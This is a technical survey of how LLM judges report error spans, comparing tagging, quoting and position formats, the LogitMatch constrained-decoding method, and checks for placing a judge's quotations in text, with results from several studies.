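The table shows character-level F1 for two of Semin and colleagues' models, with reasoning off by default. A marked character counts as correct only if its category is also right.

| Task | Model | Tagging | Bare positions | Positions with numbered input | Quoting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names | GPT-5-mini | 74.3 | 38.3 | 78.9 | 79.0 |
| Names | Qwen3-8B | 73.3 | 19.1 | 33.7 | 74.1 |
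| Learners' grammatical errors | GPT-5-mini | 37.4 | 7.7 | 27.1 | 22.4 |
| Learners' grammatical errors | Qwen3-8B | 27.2 | 10.4 | 11.0 | 12.1 |
| Translation errors | GPT-5-mini | 12.2 | 8.0 | 11.3 | 12.1 |
| Translation errors | Qwen3-8B | 10.2 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 11.4 |
| Pattern lookup | GPT-5-mini | 73.0 | 48.8 | 83.2 | 48.4 |
| Pattern lookup | Qwen3-8B | 40.2 | 34.1 | 45.4 | 42.8 |

Bare positions worked badly on all three real tasks. On translation errors, GPT-5-mini scored 19.0 even when the severity didn't have to match, which is less than the roughly 21 it would get by marking every character of every translation as an error, since error spans cover about 12% of the text in this dataset. Numbering the input helped GPT-5-mini on every task, while Qwen3-8B gained clearly only on names and pattern lookup.

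On learners' grammatical errors, tagging scores far higher than quoting for both models. Repeated words explain only part of the gap, since adding occurrence numbers closed less than a third of it for GPT-5-mini. For Qwen3-8B, combining occurrence numbers with LogitMatch, which rules out altered quotations, raised the score from 12.1 to 21.3, compared with 27.2 for tagging. Missing words may explain some of the remaining difference, because tags can directly mark where a word is missing. Semin and colleagues also point out that public training data contains many grammar corrections in XML, which could favor tags.

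This lead may not hold for reasoning models. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3-8B scored 30.8 on grammatical errors with quotations and 29.3 with tags. When the category didn't have to match, it scored 37.3 with quotations and 41.7 with tags, so it located errors better with tags but more often gave them the wrong category.

Reasoning can also make bare positions usable, because the model can count characters one by one before it answers. Reasoning raised Qwen3-8B's score on names from 19.1 to 69.8, but on the much longer learner texts the score fell from 10.4 to 6.7. Semin and colleagues found that the model sometimes counted until it hit the 16,384-token limit without giving an answer.

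### Tagged Span Annotation

For translation errors, Yeom and colleagues designed a format called Tagged Span Annotation. The model returns JSON with two fields. One holds the translation with numbered tags, and the other lists the severity and category of each tagged error. In their example, the German source says that a man arrived on Tuesday but forgot to bring the documents:

```
He arrived on <v0>Monday</v0> but forgot <v1></v1> the documents.

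0: major, accuracy/mistranslation
1: minor, accuracy/omission
```

The second pair of tags is empty and marks where "to bring" is missing. Yeom and colleagues also rewrote the examples from the GEMBA-MQM prompt in this format, which fixes two quotations that a program couldn't place. The tags now show which "wäre" is wrong, and an empty pair marks where "account holder" is missing in the German translation, replacing the English quotation. The empty tags come after a space in the example above but before one in the rewritten prompt. The WMT25 scorer ignores omissions, so this inconsistency didn't affect the results, but a metric that requires the exact position would count one of the two as wrong.

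Yeom and colleagues compared formats by changing only the prompt's instruction about the output. The scores are averages over six language pairs.

| Format | o3 | o4-mini | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quoting | 19.70 | 17.42 | 21.16 |
| Indexing with bare positions | 22.57 | 18.13 | 13.46 |
| Tagging | 27.05 | 21.26 | 20.03 |

The two reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, did best with tags, while GPT-4.1 did slightly better with quotations. The reasoning models also did better with bare positions than with quotations, and may have counted characters as Qwen3-8B did.

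Tagging gave all three models their highest recall, and o3's recall rose from 21.54 with quotations to 32.27 with tags. Štulc and Drchal tested a version of tagging that forces the model to copy the text exactly. It also missed the fewest annotated spans, on all six datasets, but the spans it marked were longer than with quotations. They explain that copying takes the model past every possible error, and at each one it has to decide whether to open a tag.

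A tagging prompt may need to discourage the model from marking too much. Yeom and colleagues told the model to mark only errors it was confident about and only the smallest faulty passage. With o3, this raised precision from 21.99 to 27.34 and F1 from 25.43 to 27.05, but lowered recall from 38.19 to 32.27.

### Why the two studies disagree on translation errors

Semin and colleagues found that tags and quotations worked about equally well for marking translation errors, but in Yeom and colleagues' tests, o3 scored more than seven points higher with tags than with quotations. Tagging makes the model mark the errors before it chooses their severity, and Yeom and colleagues suggest that o3 gained because reasoning models make better use of this intermediate step. They didn't test this explanation directly.

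Results from other reasoning models don't support it as a general rule. In Semin and colleagues' experiments, Qwen3-8B with reasoning on scored 9.8 with tags and 10.8 with quotations. In Štulc and Drchal's, Qwen3.8-27B with low reasoning effort scored 10.0 with ordinary tags and 10.1 with quotations in context, and gpt-oss-20b scored 10.2 and 11.1 respectively. Štulc and Drchal discard imperfect copies when scoring, which puts tagging at a disadvantage, but Semin and colleagues don't.

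The order of the output is another possible cause. Semin and colleagues put the severity in the opening tag, so the model chooses it before copying the faulty words. In Tagged Span Annotation, the severity comes after the whole translation. If the benefit comes from marking errors before rating them, Semin and colleagues' tags would miss it. Running the same model with both kinds of tags would test this.

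Failures to locate quotations in the translation may also have affected the results. Yeom and colleagues don't explain how they located the quotations, and if their program lost many of them, the quoting scores are too low. For this to explain why only the reasoning models gained from tags, the program must have lost more of their quotations than of GPT-4.1's, but the paper doesn't report how many quotations the program located for each model.

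Two other differences explain little. Yeom and colleagues' scorer gives half credit for an error marked with the wrong severity, but GPT-5-mini's tags and quotations score nearly the same (27.5 and 26.7) even when severity is ignored. Tagging with o3 still scored 25.43 without the instruction against overmarking, which was written for tags and may suit them better. Both other formats scored lower than that even with the instruction.

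The case for switching an existing translation judge from quotations to tags is therefore fairly weak. It is stronger for texts with many small errors, where tagging led by 15 points for both models in the table.

### How long the output gets

Semin and colleagues estimate the length of a response from the length of the text (*n* characters), the number of spans (*m*) and their average length (*l*):

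```
tagging  = n + 28m
quoting  = 13 + m(29 + l)
indexing = 17m
```

The constants count the tags, brackets and field names in their own formats, with a three-letter category name. With the averages from the reference annotations, the formulas give these lengths in characters:

| Text | Tagging | Quoting | Indexing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation (250 characters, 2.2 spans of 13.7) | 312 | 107 | 37 |
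| Learner text (867 characters, 14.1 spans of 4.2) | 1,262 | 481 | 240 |

The first two formulas imply that tagging is the shorter format only when the text outside the errors, *n* − *ml*, is shorter than 13 + *m* characters. That limit is about 15 characters, and the average translation has about 220 characters outside its errors, so tagging is shorter only if nearly the whole text is wrong.

Adding context makes the quotations much longer. An entry for "was" with five words of context takes about 80 characters, while the formula gives 33 for an average learner error without context. Fourteen entries with context are nearly as long as the tagged essay. Štulc and Drchal found that tagging gave the shorter output on these texts. On long legal passages with few spans, tagging without reasoning needed 3.6 times as many tokens as quotations with context. With reasoning, the ratio fell to 1.3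 because reasoning made up much of the output in both formats.

The input can cost more than the output. Yeom and colleagues estimate that tagging 39,684 segments with o3 cost about $139. At the prices they give, about $114 of that was for the input, which repeats the instructions and examples for every segment. They counted tokens with a separate tokenizer, so the estimate probably leaves out o3's hidden reasoning.

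### Naming a numbered sentence or message

Numbers are more reliable when the judge only has to repeat a label it can see. The program divides the text into units, such as sentences, and numbers them. The judge gives a unit's number, and the program copies that unit from its own records, so the copy is always exact.

Anthropic's *Citations*, the documentation of a feature for its Claude models, describes a system in which software splits a document into sentences before the model reads it. The model cites sentences in an internal format, and the software converts each citation into the quoted text and its position. For the document "The grass is green. The sky is blue.", an answer about grass comes with the position [0,20), which includes the space after the first sentence. An earlier version of the documentation guaranteed that citations contain "valid pointers to the provided documents",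 but a valid pointer can still lead to the wrong sentence.

In its launch announcement, Anthropic (2025) reported up to 15% better recall than most custom-built systems and quoted a customer whose rate of source hallucinations and formatting problems fell from 10% to 0%. These figures come from internal tests and a testimonial, but *VetScore* (2026) provides some independent evidence that naming a source is easier than quoting it. Six LLMs answered veterinary questions and gave source numbers and excerpts. The share of excerpts that matched the source exactly ranged from 42% for Mistral Small 4 to 93% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, while no model gave a nonexistent source number more than 2% of the time. However, checking only that a source number exists is a more lenient test, because the number can still belong to the wrong source.

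A judge that returns JSON may not work well with Anthropic's citations feature. The documentation warns that a prompt asking only for JSON can produce few or no citations, and recommends one line of text per field instead. Even then, the program has to check that each field has a citation.

Tools for auditing AI systems label each message. Inspect Scout has an LLM read transcripts of other models' conversations and answer questions about them. In an example from Meridian Labs' *LLM Scanner*, a user asks for help breaking into a neighbor's WiFi and the assistant refuses. The prompt labels these messages [M1] and [M2]. The judge writes that the assistant refused in [M2], and the program turns the label into a link to the stored message. According to Meridian Labs' *Scanner Tools*, the program splits transcripts that are too long for the model and continues the numbering across the parts, so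 no two messages share a label.

Petri, a tool in which one model tests another and a judge scores the conversation, has used both quotations and message labels. *Scorer*, a page from its older documentation, describes a field for quoted text in each highlight. In the current version, described in Meridian Labs' *Interpreting Results*, the judge's summary, justifications and highlights refer to messages by labels such as [M12], so a reader who doubts a score can go straight to the message.

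### Losing precision inside the unit

A label can't be more precise than the unit it refers to. The running example is a single sentence, so a judge that marks errors by sentence would give all three errors the position [0,54). This covers all 18 faulty characters but also 36 correct ones, for a precision of 0.33, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.50. An editor who sees the whole sentence highlighted still has to find the misspelling. Used as training labels, the same positions would mark correct words such as "documents" and "May" as errors.

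A unit can also be too small. *Concise and Sufficient Sub-Sentence Citations for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) shows a cited sentence that doesn't make clear which reef it is about, so a reader would need text from outside it to check the claim. More than half of the sentence is also irrelevant.

Smaller units reduce the first problem. Anthropic's feature lets the developer divide the text into custom blocks, which could be clauses or single words. With one word per block, "the the" would be blocks 6 to 7, counting from 0. The documentation recommends custom blocks for more precise citations, but it doesn't report how well the model cites single words. When a faulty text is split into sentences, a missing period can also merge two sentences into one unit.

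If the judge returns a sentence number with each quotation, the program can search for the quotation in that sentence instead of the whole text. If the search fails because the judge corrected "recieved" while quoting it, the program can still highlight the sentence for the editor.

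## Forcing the model to generate only text that occurs in the input

Structured output controls the format of a judge's reply, but not whether the quoted text occurs in the input. When Štulc and Drchal enforced the JSON format for quotations with context, unusable replies fell from 0.54% to 0.01%. But the program couldn't find the context for 9.2% of the spans, up from 8.5% without enforcement.

Structured output is a form of constrained decoding. LLGuidance's *llg go brrr*, an introduction to one such tool, describes this as setting the probability of every invalid token to zero while the model generates. The JSON rules are the same for every input text, so they can require a string but can't require that it be copied from the input. Štulc and Drchal trace this limit to the context-free grammars that these tools typically use, which cannot describe the set of all texts followed by an exact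 copy of themselves.

A program can avoid this problem by deriving the rules from the text itself. LogitMatch, which Semin and colleagues developed, does this for quotations.

### How LogitMatch works

LogitMatch changes the token scores during generation and leaves the model itself unchanged. It has three modes:

1. **Default.** The model generates normally. This covers the brackets, the field names and any explanation.
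2. **Select.** Once the model has written `"text": "`, it can choose only a token that occurs in the input.
3. **Copy.** After that first token, it can choose only the token that comes next in the input or a closing quotation mark. The quotation mark returns it to default mode.

The model still decides where the quotation starts and ends. The published pseudocode tracks only one position in the input, but if the first token is "the" and it occurs twice, an implementation has to track both positions until the next token rules one out.

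Tokenization complicates this because the same string can be split in different ways. The input "Hello." may consist of the tokens "Hello" and ".", while the model starts its copy with "Hel". A program that compared whole tokens would then block a correct copy. In copy mode, LogitMatch therefore allows every token that matches the beginning of the remaining text, so "lo" can follow "Hel".

Quotation marks cause a second difficulty because one token can contain both the opening mark and the first letters of the quotation, as in `"London`. The program has to check those letters too. A token can also combine the last letters of the quotation, the closing mark and a comma. LogitMatch allows such a token if the text before the closing mark correctly continues the passage.

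Passages that contain quotation marks need extra handling because the published algorithm treats a quotation mark as the end of the copy, and its description doesn't mention the backslashes that JSON requires. Zhang and colleagues tested a simpler decoder that blocked everything except continuations of the source. It raised the share of code snippets copied exactly from 76.9% to 89.4%, but the share fell from 13.7% to zero for contract clauses, which the models had to place inside JSON strings.

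### The running example, token by token

Suppose the judge is reporting the misspelling in "The recieved documents was sent on the the 5th of May" and has just opened the *text* field. The table shows made-up probabilities for the first token of the quotation and ignores spaces before words.

| Next token | Without LogitMatch | With LogitMatch |
|---|---|---|
| "received" | 0.90 | 0 |
| "rec" | 0.06 | 0.75 |
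| "was" | 0.01 | 0.125 |
| "the" | 0.01 | 0.125 |
| Other tokens, none of them in the text | 0.02 | 0 |

The program blocks "received" and rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. At temperature 0, the model now picks "rec". Without the constraint, it might continue with "eived", but the input continues with "ieved", so the program allows only "ieved", the start of it, such as "i", or a closing quotation mark. If the model completes the word and stops, the quotation is "recieved" and the program finds it at [4,12).

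The quotation can still start or end in the wrong place. At temperature 1, these probabilities give the model a one in four chance of starting on "was" or "the" instead. It can also close the quotation after "rec", which marks only three of the eight characters. Stopping early does more harm if the model tries to correct the verb while quoting "documents was". After copying "documents", it can't write "were" and may close the quotation there, so the program marks [13,22), the correct word "documents".

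### Effects on accuracy

The table shows the character-level F1 of Qwen3-8B with reasoning off. The last column gives LogitMatch's standard deviation across five random seeds, averaged over the four open models.

| Task | Exact matching | LogitMatch | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learners' grammatical errors | 12.1 | 17.4 | 1.61 |
| Translation errors | 11.4 | 11.2 | 0.51 |
| Names | 74.1 | 73.3 | 0.35 |
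| Pattern lookup | 42.8 | 40.1 | 0.43 |

The gain on grammatical errors is more than three times the spread, although results became less stable (the standard deviation with exact matching was 0.42). The change on translation errors is within the noise. Enforcing the JSON schema without LogitMatch left the grammar score at 12.0. LogitMatch also restricts the category field to valid labels, but this explains little of the gain. When structured output guaranteed valid labels for both methods, the score still rose from 12.0 to 16.8.

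Other models differ. The next table compares exact matching with LogitMatch when both use occurrence numbers.

| Model | Learners' grammatical errors | Names | Pattern lookup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 15.4 → 21.3 | 73.0 → 72.4 | 70.1 → 68.6 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 18.6 → 24.4 | 78.3 → 75.2 | 69.1 → 68.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 20.8 → 20.5 | 81.6 → 79.1 | 86.5 → 86.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 38.6 → 45.1 | 88.2 → 89.8 | 94.7 → 94.7 |

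With LogitMatch, three models gained about six points on grammatical errors, while Llama gained nothing. Semin and colleagues write that the method improves results on both grammatical errors and names, but on names these figures show an improvement only for Gemma. Llama's overall score on names fell, even though LogitMatch fixed its "Saint-Gaudens" quotation by making it include the spaces around the hyphen. Semin (2026), in *Span Labeling with Decoder-Only Large Language Models*, a master's thesis on the same method, sums up the effect as a "negligible F1 change", which fits most of the results but not the grammar scores.

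It is unclear how much of the gain on grammatical errors came from handling the unusual spacing in the learner texts, which normalizing spaces before the search could also do. Semin and colleagues didn't compare LogitMatch with normalization or approximate matching. Reasoning also reduces the benefit. With reasoning on, LogitMatch raised Qwen3-8B's grammar score from 30.8 to 33.6. When structured output was used as well, the score rose only from 34.6 to 34.8.

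### Constraining a tagged copy

LogitMatch can't distinguish between identical passages, such as the two words in "the the", so the pipeline still needs an occurrence number or some context.

Štulc and Drchal avoid this by constraining tagging instead. Their program tracks how much of the text the model has copied. At each step, the model can only copy the next characters or write a tag, and it can't finish before it reaches the end of the text. A tag around the second "the" therefore gives the position [39,42) without a search. Semin and colleagues had tried something similar but gave up because of tokenization problems where tags meet the text. Štulc and Drchal compare bytes instead of whole tokens, which also lets a tag open in the middle of a word.

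Only 56 of 255,312 constrained generations failed to reproduce the input, and the constraint had no measurable effect on speed. On the learner texts, Gemma 4 31B scored higher with constrained tagging (50.7) than with LogitMatch (41.7), but Qwen3-8B scored lower with constrained tagging (15.7) than with LogitMatch (17.4). The comparison is rough because the two studies used different prompts.

Constrained generation guarantees that a marked position exists in the input, but the position can still be wrong. When models marked names in news text, 12.8% of the spans from constrained tagging had the right label but the wrong boundaries, compared with 3.7% of the spans from quotations in context.

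### Forcing an invented quotation onto real text

Exact matching discards many of the errors that a judge makes up, but LogitMatch removes this safeguard. Once the model opens the *text* field, it has to choose a token from the input, and the published algorithm doesn't allow an empty string. A judge that would have invented a quotation therefore quotes a real passage instead, and nothing in the output shows the substitution.

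The same can happen to a real error. In the earlier dosing example, "Give 15 mg at 8 am and 50 mg at 8 pm", the judge starts to misquote the evening dose as "15 mg at 8 pm". LogitMatch allows "15 mg at 8", but then only "am" can follow, so the judge quotes the correct morning dose instead. Approximate matching would select the same text, but here the match is exact, so there is no low similarity score to raise suspicion.

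No published work appears to have measured how often this happens to a judge's quotations. The closest measurement is in *Repair, Not Improvement* (Lee, 2026), which studied small models that choose a software tool for a user's request. For 200 of the requests, none of the ten available tools was suitable, so the correct answer was "None". The constraint limited the answer to the ten names or "None", so the model could still decline. Qwen3-0.6B correctly declined 65.0% of the time when generating freely in English, but only 35.5% of the time under the constraint. Of this 29.5-point drop, 6 points came from ending the answer after one line and 23.5 from restricting the tokens.

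Lee tested three models in English and Korean. Under the constraint, correct refusals fell clearly in four of the six model-language combinations and rose clearly in none, while accuracy on requests that needed a tool rose in all six. The constraint made the models more likely to name a tool. The effect may differ in size for a judge that quotes, because quoting is a different task from choosing a tool and none of the models has more than 4 billion parameters. But a judge using LogitMatch has less freedom than Lee's models, because it can decline only by not starting an entry.

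Štulc and Drchal's results for toxic comments suggest a similar problem. Almost half of these comments contain no passage that most annotators marked as toxic. When the program discarded inexact copies instead of preventing them, five of the six model settings scored higher than with the constraint. The smallest model scored 28.7 without the constraint and 13.2 with it. The constraint probably kept false alarms that would otherwise have been discarded as inexact copies, though Štulc and Drchal didn't test this.

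A pipeline could keep some of the lost information by recording what Lee calls the masked mass, the total probability the model gave to tokens that the program then blocked. In the "received" example it is 0.92. In an exploratory analysis, Lee found that masked mass did not predict whether the constraint would do harm when it was below about 0.48, but predicted it strongly above that level. A high value doesn't show whether the judge corrected a real misspelling or invented an error, so it is better used to flag a quotation than to discard it.

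Another option is to let the judge quote freely and apply LogitMatch only if the search fails. The pipeline can then compare the original quotation with the forced one.

### Models that don't expose their token scores

LogitMatch needs to change the token scores at every step, so Semin and colleagues couldn't run it on GPT-5-mini. Constrained tagging has the same limitation. According to its documentation, Guidance, a library for controlling model output, fully supports constraints only for models that run locally and supports only JSON generation for OpenAI's models.

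For short texts, a JSON schema can partly make up for this by listing the permitted values of a field. The running example has 11 words and therefore 66 runs of consecutive words, so the schema could list them all and the judge would have to pick one. A text of 1,000 words, however, has 500,500 such runs. The list would be much shorter if the judge first named a sentence and then picked a run of words within it. Choosing from a list carries the same risk that a judge about to invent a quotation will have to pick real text instead.

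### Training models to quote exactly

Constrained quoting is older than LogitMatch. Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, describe GopherCite, a 280-billion-parameter DeepMind model that supports its answers with quotations from web pages. They found it hard to get exact quotations, especially long ones, by prompting alone. They therefore let the model write its answer freely, but inside a quotation they allowed only tokens that began, continued or ended a passage from the retrieved pages.

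They also trained the model to quote, and after just 60 training steps it could quote perfectly without the constraint about 75% of the time on new data. In a later stage of training, they penalized any quotation that differed from its source in more than capitalization. They needed this penalty even with the constraint, because their constrained decoder was an unfinished prototype. The resulting model still sometimes chose misleading passages as evidence.

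Zhang and colleagues trained an add-on, CopyGen, to decide when to copy, leaving the LLM unchanged. When the latest output matches a passage in the source, CopyGen proposes a longer stretch of that passage, and the LLM scores each token. CopyGen then adjusts the source token's margin over other tokens by a small learned amount, raising it where the correct token scored just below another and lowering it where the copy should end. Unlike LogitMatch, it can let the model depart from the source. Across three small models, it raised the share of exact copies from 52% to 70%, and from 91% to 95% when the models were also fine-tuned. It also made generation about 15 times faster because it can accept many tokens at once.

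Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues (2025), in *Even Small Reasoners Should Quote Their Sources*, trained two models, with about 350 million and 1 billion parameters, to include literal quotations in their answers. They removed training examples with invented quotations. Their benchmarks measured only whether the answers were correct, so the results don't show how often the models quoted exactly.

All three projects trained models to copy source material rather than quote errors. GemSpanEval, the version of Gemma 3 fine-tuned on human error annotations, is closer to what a judge needs. A developer could also create training data with a program that inserts misspellings and wrong dates into clean text. The program would record the exact text and position of each error, so it could generate as many examples with correct quotations as training required.

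## Checks to run on a judge that quotes

A pipeline can use a judge's quotations without trusting anything else the judge copies. MedVision, a benchmark that tests how well AI models measure things in medical images, reads their answers this way. Its original parser accepted an answer only between answer tags, so a model that measured a tumor correctly but wrote `**Answer:** 408.2, 326.4` got no credit. A second model, Gemma 4 31B, now rereads every response to find answers in other formats, according to MedVision's *LLM-judge output parsing*.

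MedVision calls this second model a judge, but the model extracts answers and doesn't grade them. It isn't given the image or the correct answer. It has to quote the sentence that contains the answer, and a program finds the quotation in the response and reads the digits from it. If the judge quotes "408.2" correctly but gives the number as 402.8, the program still records 408.2.

A pipeline that accepts approximate matches should read digits from the response, because the judge's quotation may contain a wrong digit. For the same reason, a program that shows errors to an editor should take the text from the response at the matched position, never from the quotation.

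Every response ends up in one of four groups:

| Outcome | Meaning | Counts as readable |
|---|---|---|
| Answer in the expected format | The strict parser had already found it | yes |
| Answer in another format | The judge found it and the program located the quotation | yes |
| No answer stated | The tested model declined or stopped early | no |
| Undetermined | The strict parser failed and the judge's output was unusable | no |

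The last two rows separate failures of the tested model from failures of the pipeline. The judge can add answers that the strict parser missed, but it can't change an answer that the parser found.

| Task | Responses | Readable by the strict parser | Readable with the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tumors and lesions | 43,938 | 77.0% | 89.7% |
| Angles and distances | 37,080 | 73.8% | 90.1% |
| Detection | 415,278 | 93.4% | 98.4% |

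These percentages, which MedVision calls success rates, exactly mirror the parser's rejection rates, so they measure whether the pipeline could read an answer, not whether the answer was right. For Llama-3.2-11B, the rate on tumors and lesions rose from 14.5% to 97.9%, so nearly all of its apparent failures came from formatting.

In MedVision, the judge was needed only for the roughly 47,000 of 496,000 responses that the strict parser rejected. About 2,000 of these remained undetermined, which is 0.4% of all responses but about 4% of those that needed the judge. MedVision counts them as unreadable and therefore describes the improvement as a minimum. Even 4% would be optimistic for a judge that quotes errors, because MedVision's judge mostly copies sentences that it has no reason to correct.

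In MedVision, the judge also rereads the responses that the strict parser could handle, which shows how often the two agree. Those responses follow the expected format, so the agreement rate may overstate how well the judge reads the responses that the parser could not handle.

### Why repeated runs differ

MedVision warns that its judge gives different output when a run is repeated, even on identical hardware and with the model always picking the top-scoring token. This happens because a server processes several requests together, and grouping them differently can change the rounding and therefore the verdict (Anichkov, Vinogradov and colleagues, 2026, *TenetBench*).

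Small changes in how many quotations can be located in the text can be noise. Zhang and colleagues had fourteen models support clinical claims with quotations and ran each model three times. The share of claude-haiku-4.5's claims with a verified quotation was 56.5%, 55.8% and 59.3%. If that share is two points higher in a single run with a new prompt, the prompt may have had no effect.

MedVision advises keeping the judge's saved replies as the permanent record. Saved replies also let a developer compare two search methods on the same quotations. The pipeline labels each reply with a fingerprint of the prompt and token limit that produced it, and does not combine replies with different fingerprints.

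### The checks in order

Some of these checks are published practice, at least in related tasks. Others, marked "derived", follow from the failures described in earlier sections.

| Check | Fault it catches | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Compare the text at the stored position with the stored span | Wrong position conversions | Published |
| 2. Count every quotation before discarding any | Hidden losses | Published |
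| 3. Log each kind of match separately | Formatting changes that look like invented quotations, and repeated strings | Published; derived for repeated strings |
| 4. Ask again and name the failed quotation | Occasional copying errors | Derived from published retries of unusable replies |
| 5. Report placement by judge, language and error type | Losses concentrated in one group | Published by model and data field; otherwise derived |
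| 6. Score unplaced quotations in the best and worst way | Rankings that depend on lost quotations | Derived |
| 7. Plant known errors | Errors the judge finds but the program loses or misplaces | Published for legal citations; derived for typos and repeated words |
| 8. Read discarded cases by hand | Bugs in the search or in the check itself | Published |

### Positions, counts and kinds of match

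The position check is one line of code, `text[start:end] == span`. It catches byte positions read as character positions and inclusive ends read as exclusive. `span` is the text the search found, which can differ from the judge's quotation if the match was approximate, so the pipeline should store both. The check should run on the finished file, because it can't fail if it runs right after the program has cut the span out of the text. It also can't detect quotations that the program has already dropped, so Bar-Shalom and colleagues learned little from it about altered quotations in their audit.

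The pipeline needs to track the placement rate, which is the number of quotations it placed in the text divided by the number the judge returned. It has to count the returned quotations before any filter runs. It should count unparseable replies separately, because nobody knows how many quotations they contained.

The clinical study shows how much the denominator matters. For gpt-4.1-mini, quotations fully supported 75 claims, which is 36.2% of the 207 claims with a verified quotation but only 13.2% of all 570 claims the model made.

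A single placement rate still combines very different cases. TenetBench tests whether AI assistants help professionals break their codes of ethics, and its judge quotes the assistant's answer as evidence. Its 1,343 quotations divide as follows:

| Result of the search | Quotations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 837 | 62.3% |
| Match after ignoring Markdown formatting | 288 | 21.4% |
| Shortened or reordered | 133 | 9.9% |
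| Not in the answer | 85 | 6.3% |

The placement rate is 62.3% if only exact matches count and 93.7% if all of the first three rows count. Both rates are below the 95% threshold that Anichkov and colleagues had set. More than half of the quotations that failed exact matching differed only in formatting marks such as asterisks, which a program can ignore.

Two judges with similar pass rates may also need different repairs. In the clinical study, 69.0% of claude-haiku-4.5's quotations and 66.2% of gpt-4.1-mini's passed the check. For claude-haiku-4.5, 23.9 percentage points of that rate came from quotations that passed only because the check ignored formatting. For gpt-4.1-mini, the same allowance added 3.1 points, and another 7.3 came from quotations that passed only because the check allowed an ellipsis.

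The log should also record how many places in the text each quotation matches, because otherwise a repeated word, like "the" in the running example, counts as an ordinary exact match.

Pipelines also differ in what they do with a quotation they can't place. The one in *A Unifying Scheme for Extractive Content Selection Tasks* (2025) discards it. The system in *OpenNovelty* (2026), which checks whether research papers are new, keeps the quotation but flags it as not found, so that it can be audited later. If the system decides that an earlier paper refutes a claim of novelty but has no verified quotation to support that verdict, it automatically reverses the verdict. But this makes papers look more original whenever the model miscopies a quotation, just as dropping an unplaced error makes a translation look better.

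### Asking the judge again

In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) allow their judge one retry if the program can't process its reply. A pipeline can also allow one retry for a single quotation. For example, if the search for "received" fails, the program can tell the judge that this string doesn't occur in the text and ask for an exact copy, including any mistakes.

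The retry can fail for the same reason as the first attempt, especially since the new message repeats the corrected spelling and gives the model another chance to copy it. It can also produce a quotation for a different error. Some precautions reduce these risks:

- Allow the judge to withdraw the error. A judge that must return real text may quote a correct passage, as can happen with constrained decoding.
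- Keep the first quotation and compare it with the second. "Received" and "recieved" are two edits apart, while a completely different string suggests that the judge has switched to another passage.
- Report the placement rate before and after the retry. Otherwise a judge that often miscopies looks as reliable as one that copies correctly the first time.

### Finding where the losses are

An average can hide a group in which most quotations fail. *A Registry-Bound LLM Pipeline for Evidence-Grounded Trait Extraction* reports that leaving out one of the species pipeline's 39 traits raised the share of stored quotations found in the source text from 90.12% to 93.49%. The underlying counts imply that only about 20% of that trait's quotations matched.

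MedVision's overall rate of undetermined responses, 0.4%, could hide a similar problem, because 84% of all responses come from the detection task. If every undetermined response came from the task on angles and distances, that task's rate would be about 5%.

For a judge that marks errors, grouping the quotations by judge model, language and error type is useful. The error type has to be the one the judge assigned, because an unplaced quotation can't be paired with a human annotation. Failure rates from small groups are uncertain. Even if a program places all 50 quotations in a group, the true failure rate could be as high as about 6%, at the 95% confidence level.

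### Scores with an upper and a lower bound

When some quotations remain unplaced, the pipeline can report a range instead of a single score. Let *U* be the number of characters in the unplaced quotations, while *G*, *J* and *B* again count the characters in the human annotators' spans, the judge's placed spans and their overlap. Ignoring severity, character-level F1 is then:

```
discarded  = 2B / (J + G)
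worst case = 2B / (J + U + G)
best case  = 2(B + min(U, G − B)) / (J + U + G)
```

In the worst case, every unplaced quotation is a false alarm. In the best case, each one refers to a real error that no other span covers. Both figures are approximate because an altered quotation can be slightly longer or shorter than the passage it was meant to copy.

Suppose the annotators marked 1,000 characters. Judge A has 900 characters in placed spans, 380 of them correct, and another 100 in unplaced quotations. Judge B has 1,000 characters in placed spans, 400 of them correct, and no unplaced quotations. If the pipeline discards what it can't place, both judges score 0.40. But A's range runs from 0.38 to 0.48, so A could be slightly worse than B or clearly better. The developer needs to recover some of A's unplaced quotations before choosing between them.

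A quality score should also be given as a range, because under the 2026 WMT weights, dropping an unplaced major error rather than counting it changes the score by 10 points.

These ranges cover only quotations that the search failed to place. A quotation matched to the wrong passage counts as placed, so a narrow range doesn't show that the positions are right.

### Planting errors with known positions

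Errors planted by a program can reveal when a judge reports the wrong position, because the program records where it put each one. *Is this Citation on Point?* (Verma, 2026) used a program to change the case or page number in real legal citations and tested whether LLMs would notice. Verma had first tried having an LLM introduce the errors, but it often altered unrelated text. A simple program that swaps two letters or doubles a word avoids this problem.

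The planted errors should resemble the cases that cause trouble:

| Planted error | Fault it exposes |
|---|---|
| A misspelling | The judge corrects it while quoting |
| A misspelling in a text that also contains the correct form | The search finds the correct word instead |
| A doubled word | The judge merges the two words, or the program marks only one |
| One wrong comma among several | The program marks the first comma |
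| A wrong dose close to a similar, correct one | Approximate matching picks the correct dose |
| A missing word | The judge has no text to quote |

Because the program has both the faulty and the correct form of each planted error, it can recognize "received" as a corrected copy of the planted "recieved". Detection can therefore be measured separately from placement. If a judge reports 95 of 100 planted misspellings and the program places 60 of those correctly, the detection rate is 95% and the placement rate is 63% (60 of 95). An ordinary test would show only the 60 correctly placed errors.

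The judge should also see each text without the planted error. If it marks the same passage in both versions, it was probably not responding to the error.

A developer can also test the search by looking for quotations in the wrong texts and counting how many the program places. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) ran a similar control in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, where a small LLM decided whether a judge's complaint referred to an error that humans had marked. When they paired complaints with errors from unrelated texts, the LLM accepted 0 of 298 pairs in one dataset and 3 of 300 in another. Searching the wrong texts will understate the risk of misplacing a quotation, though, because the passages that are easiest to confuse, such as two similar doses, usually occur in the same text.

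### Reading the discarded quotations

A hand audit should start with the quotations that the program discarded, since nobody sees them otherwise. The program may have discarded some of them because of its own bugs, as when escaped quotation marks made the species pipeline's check fail.

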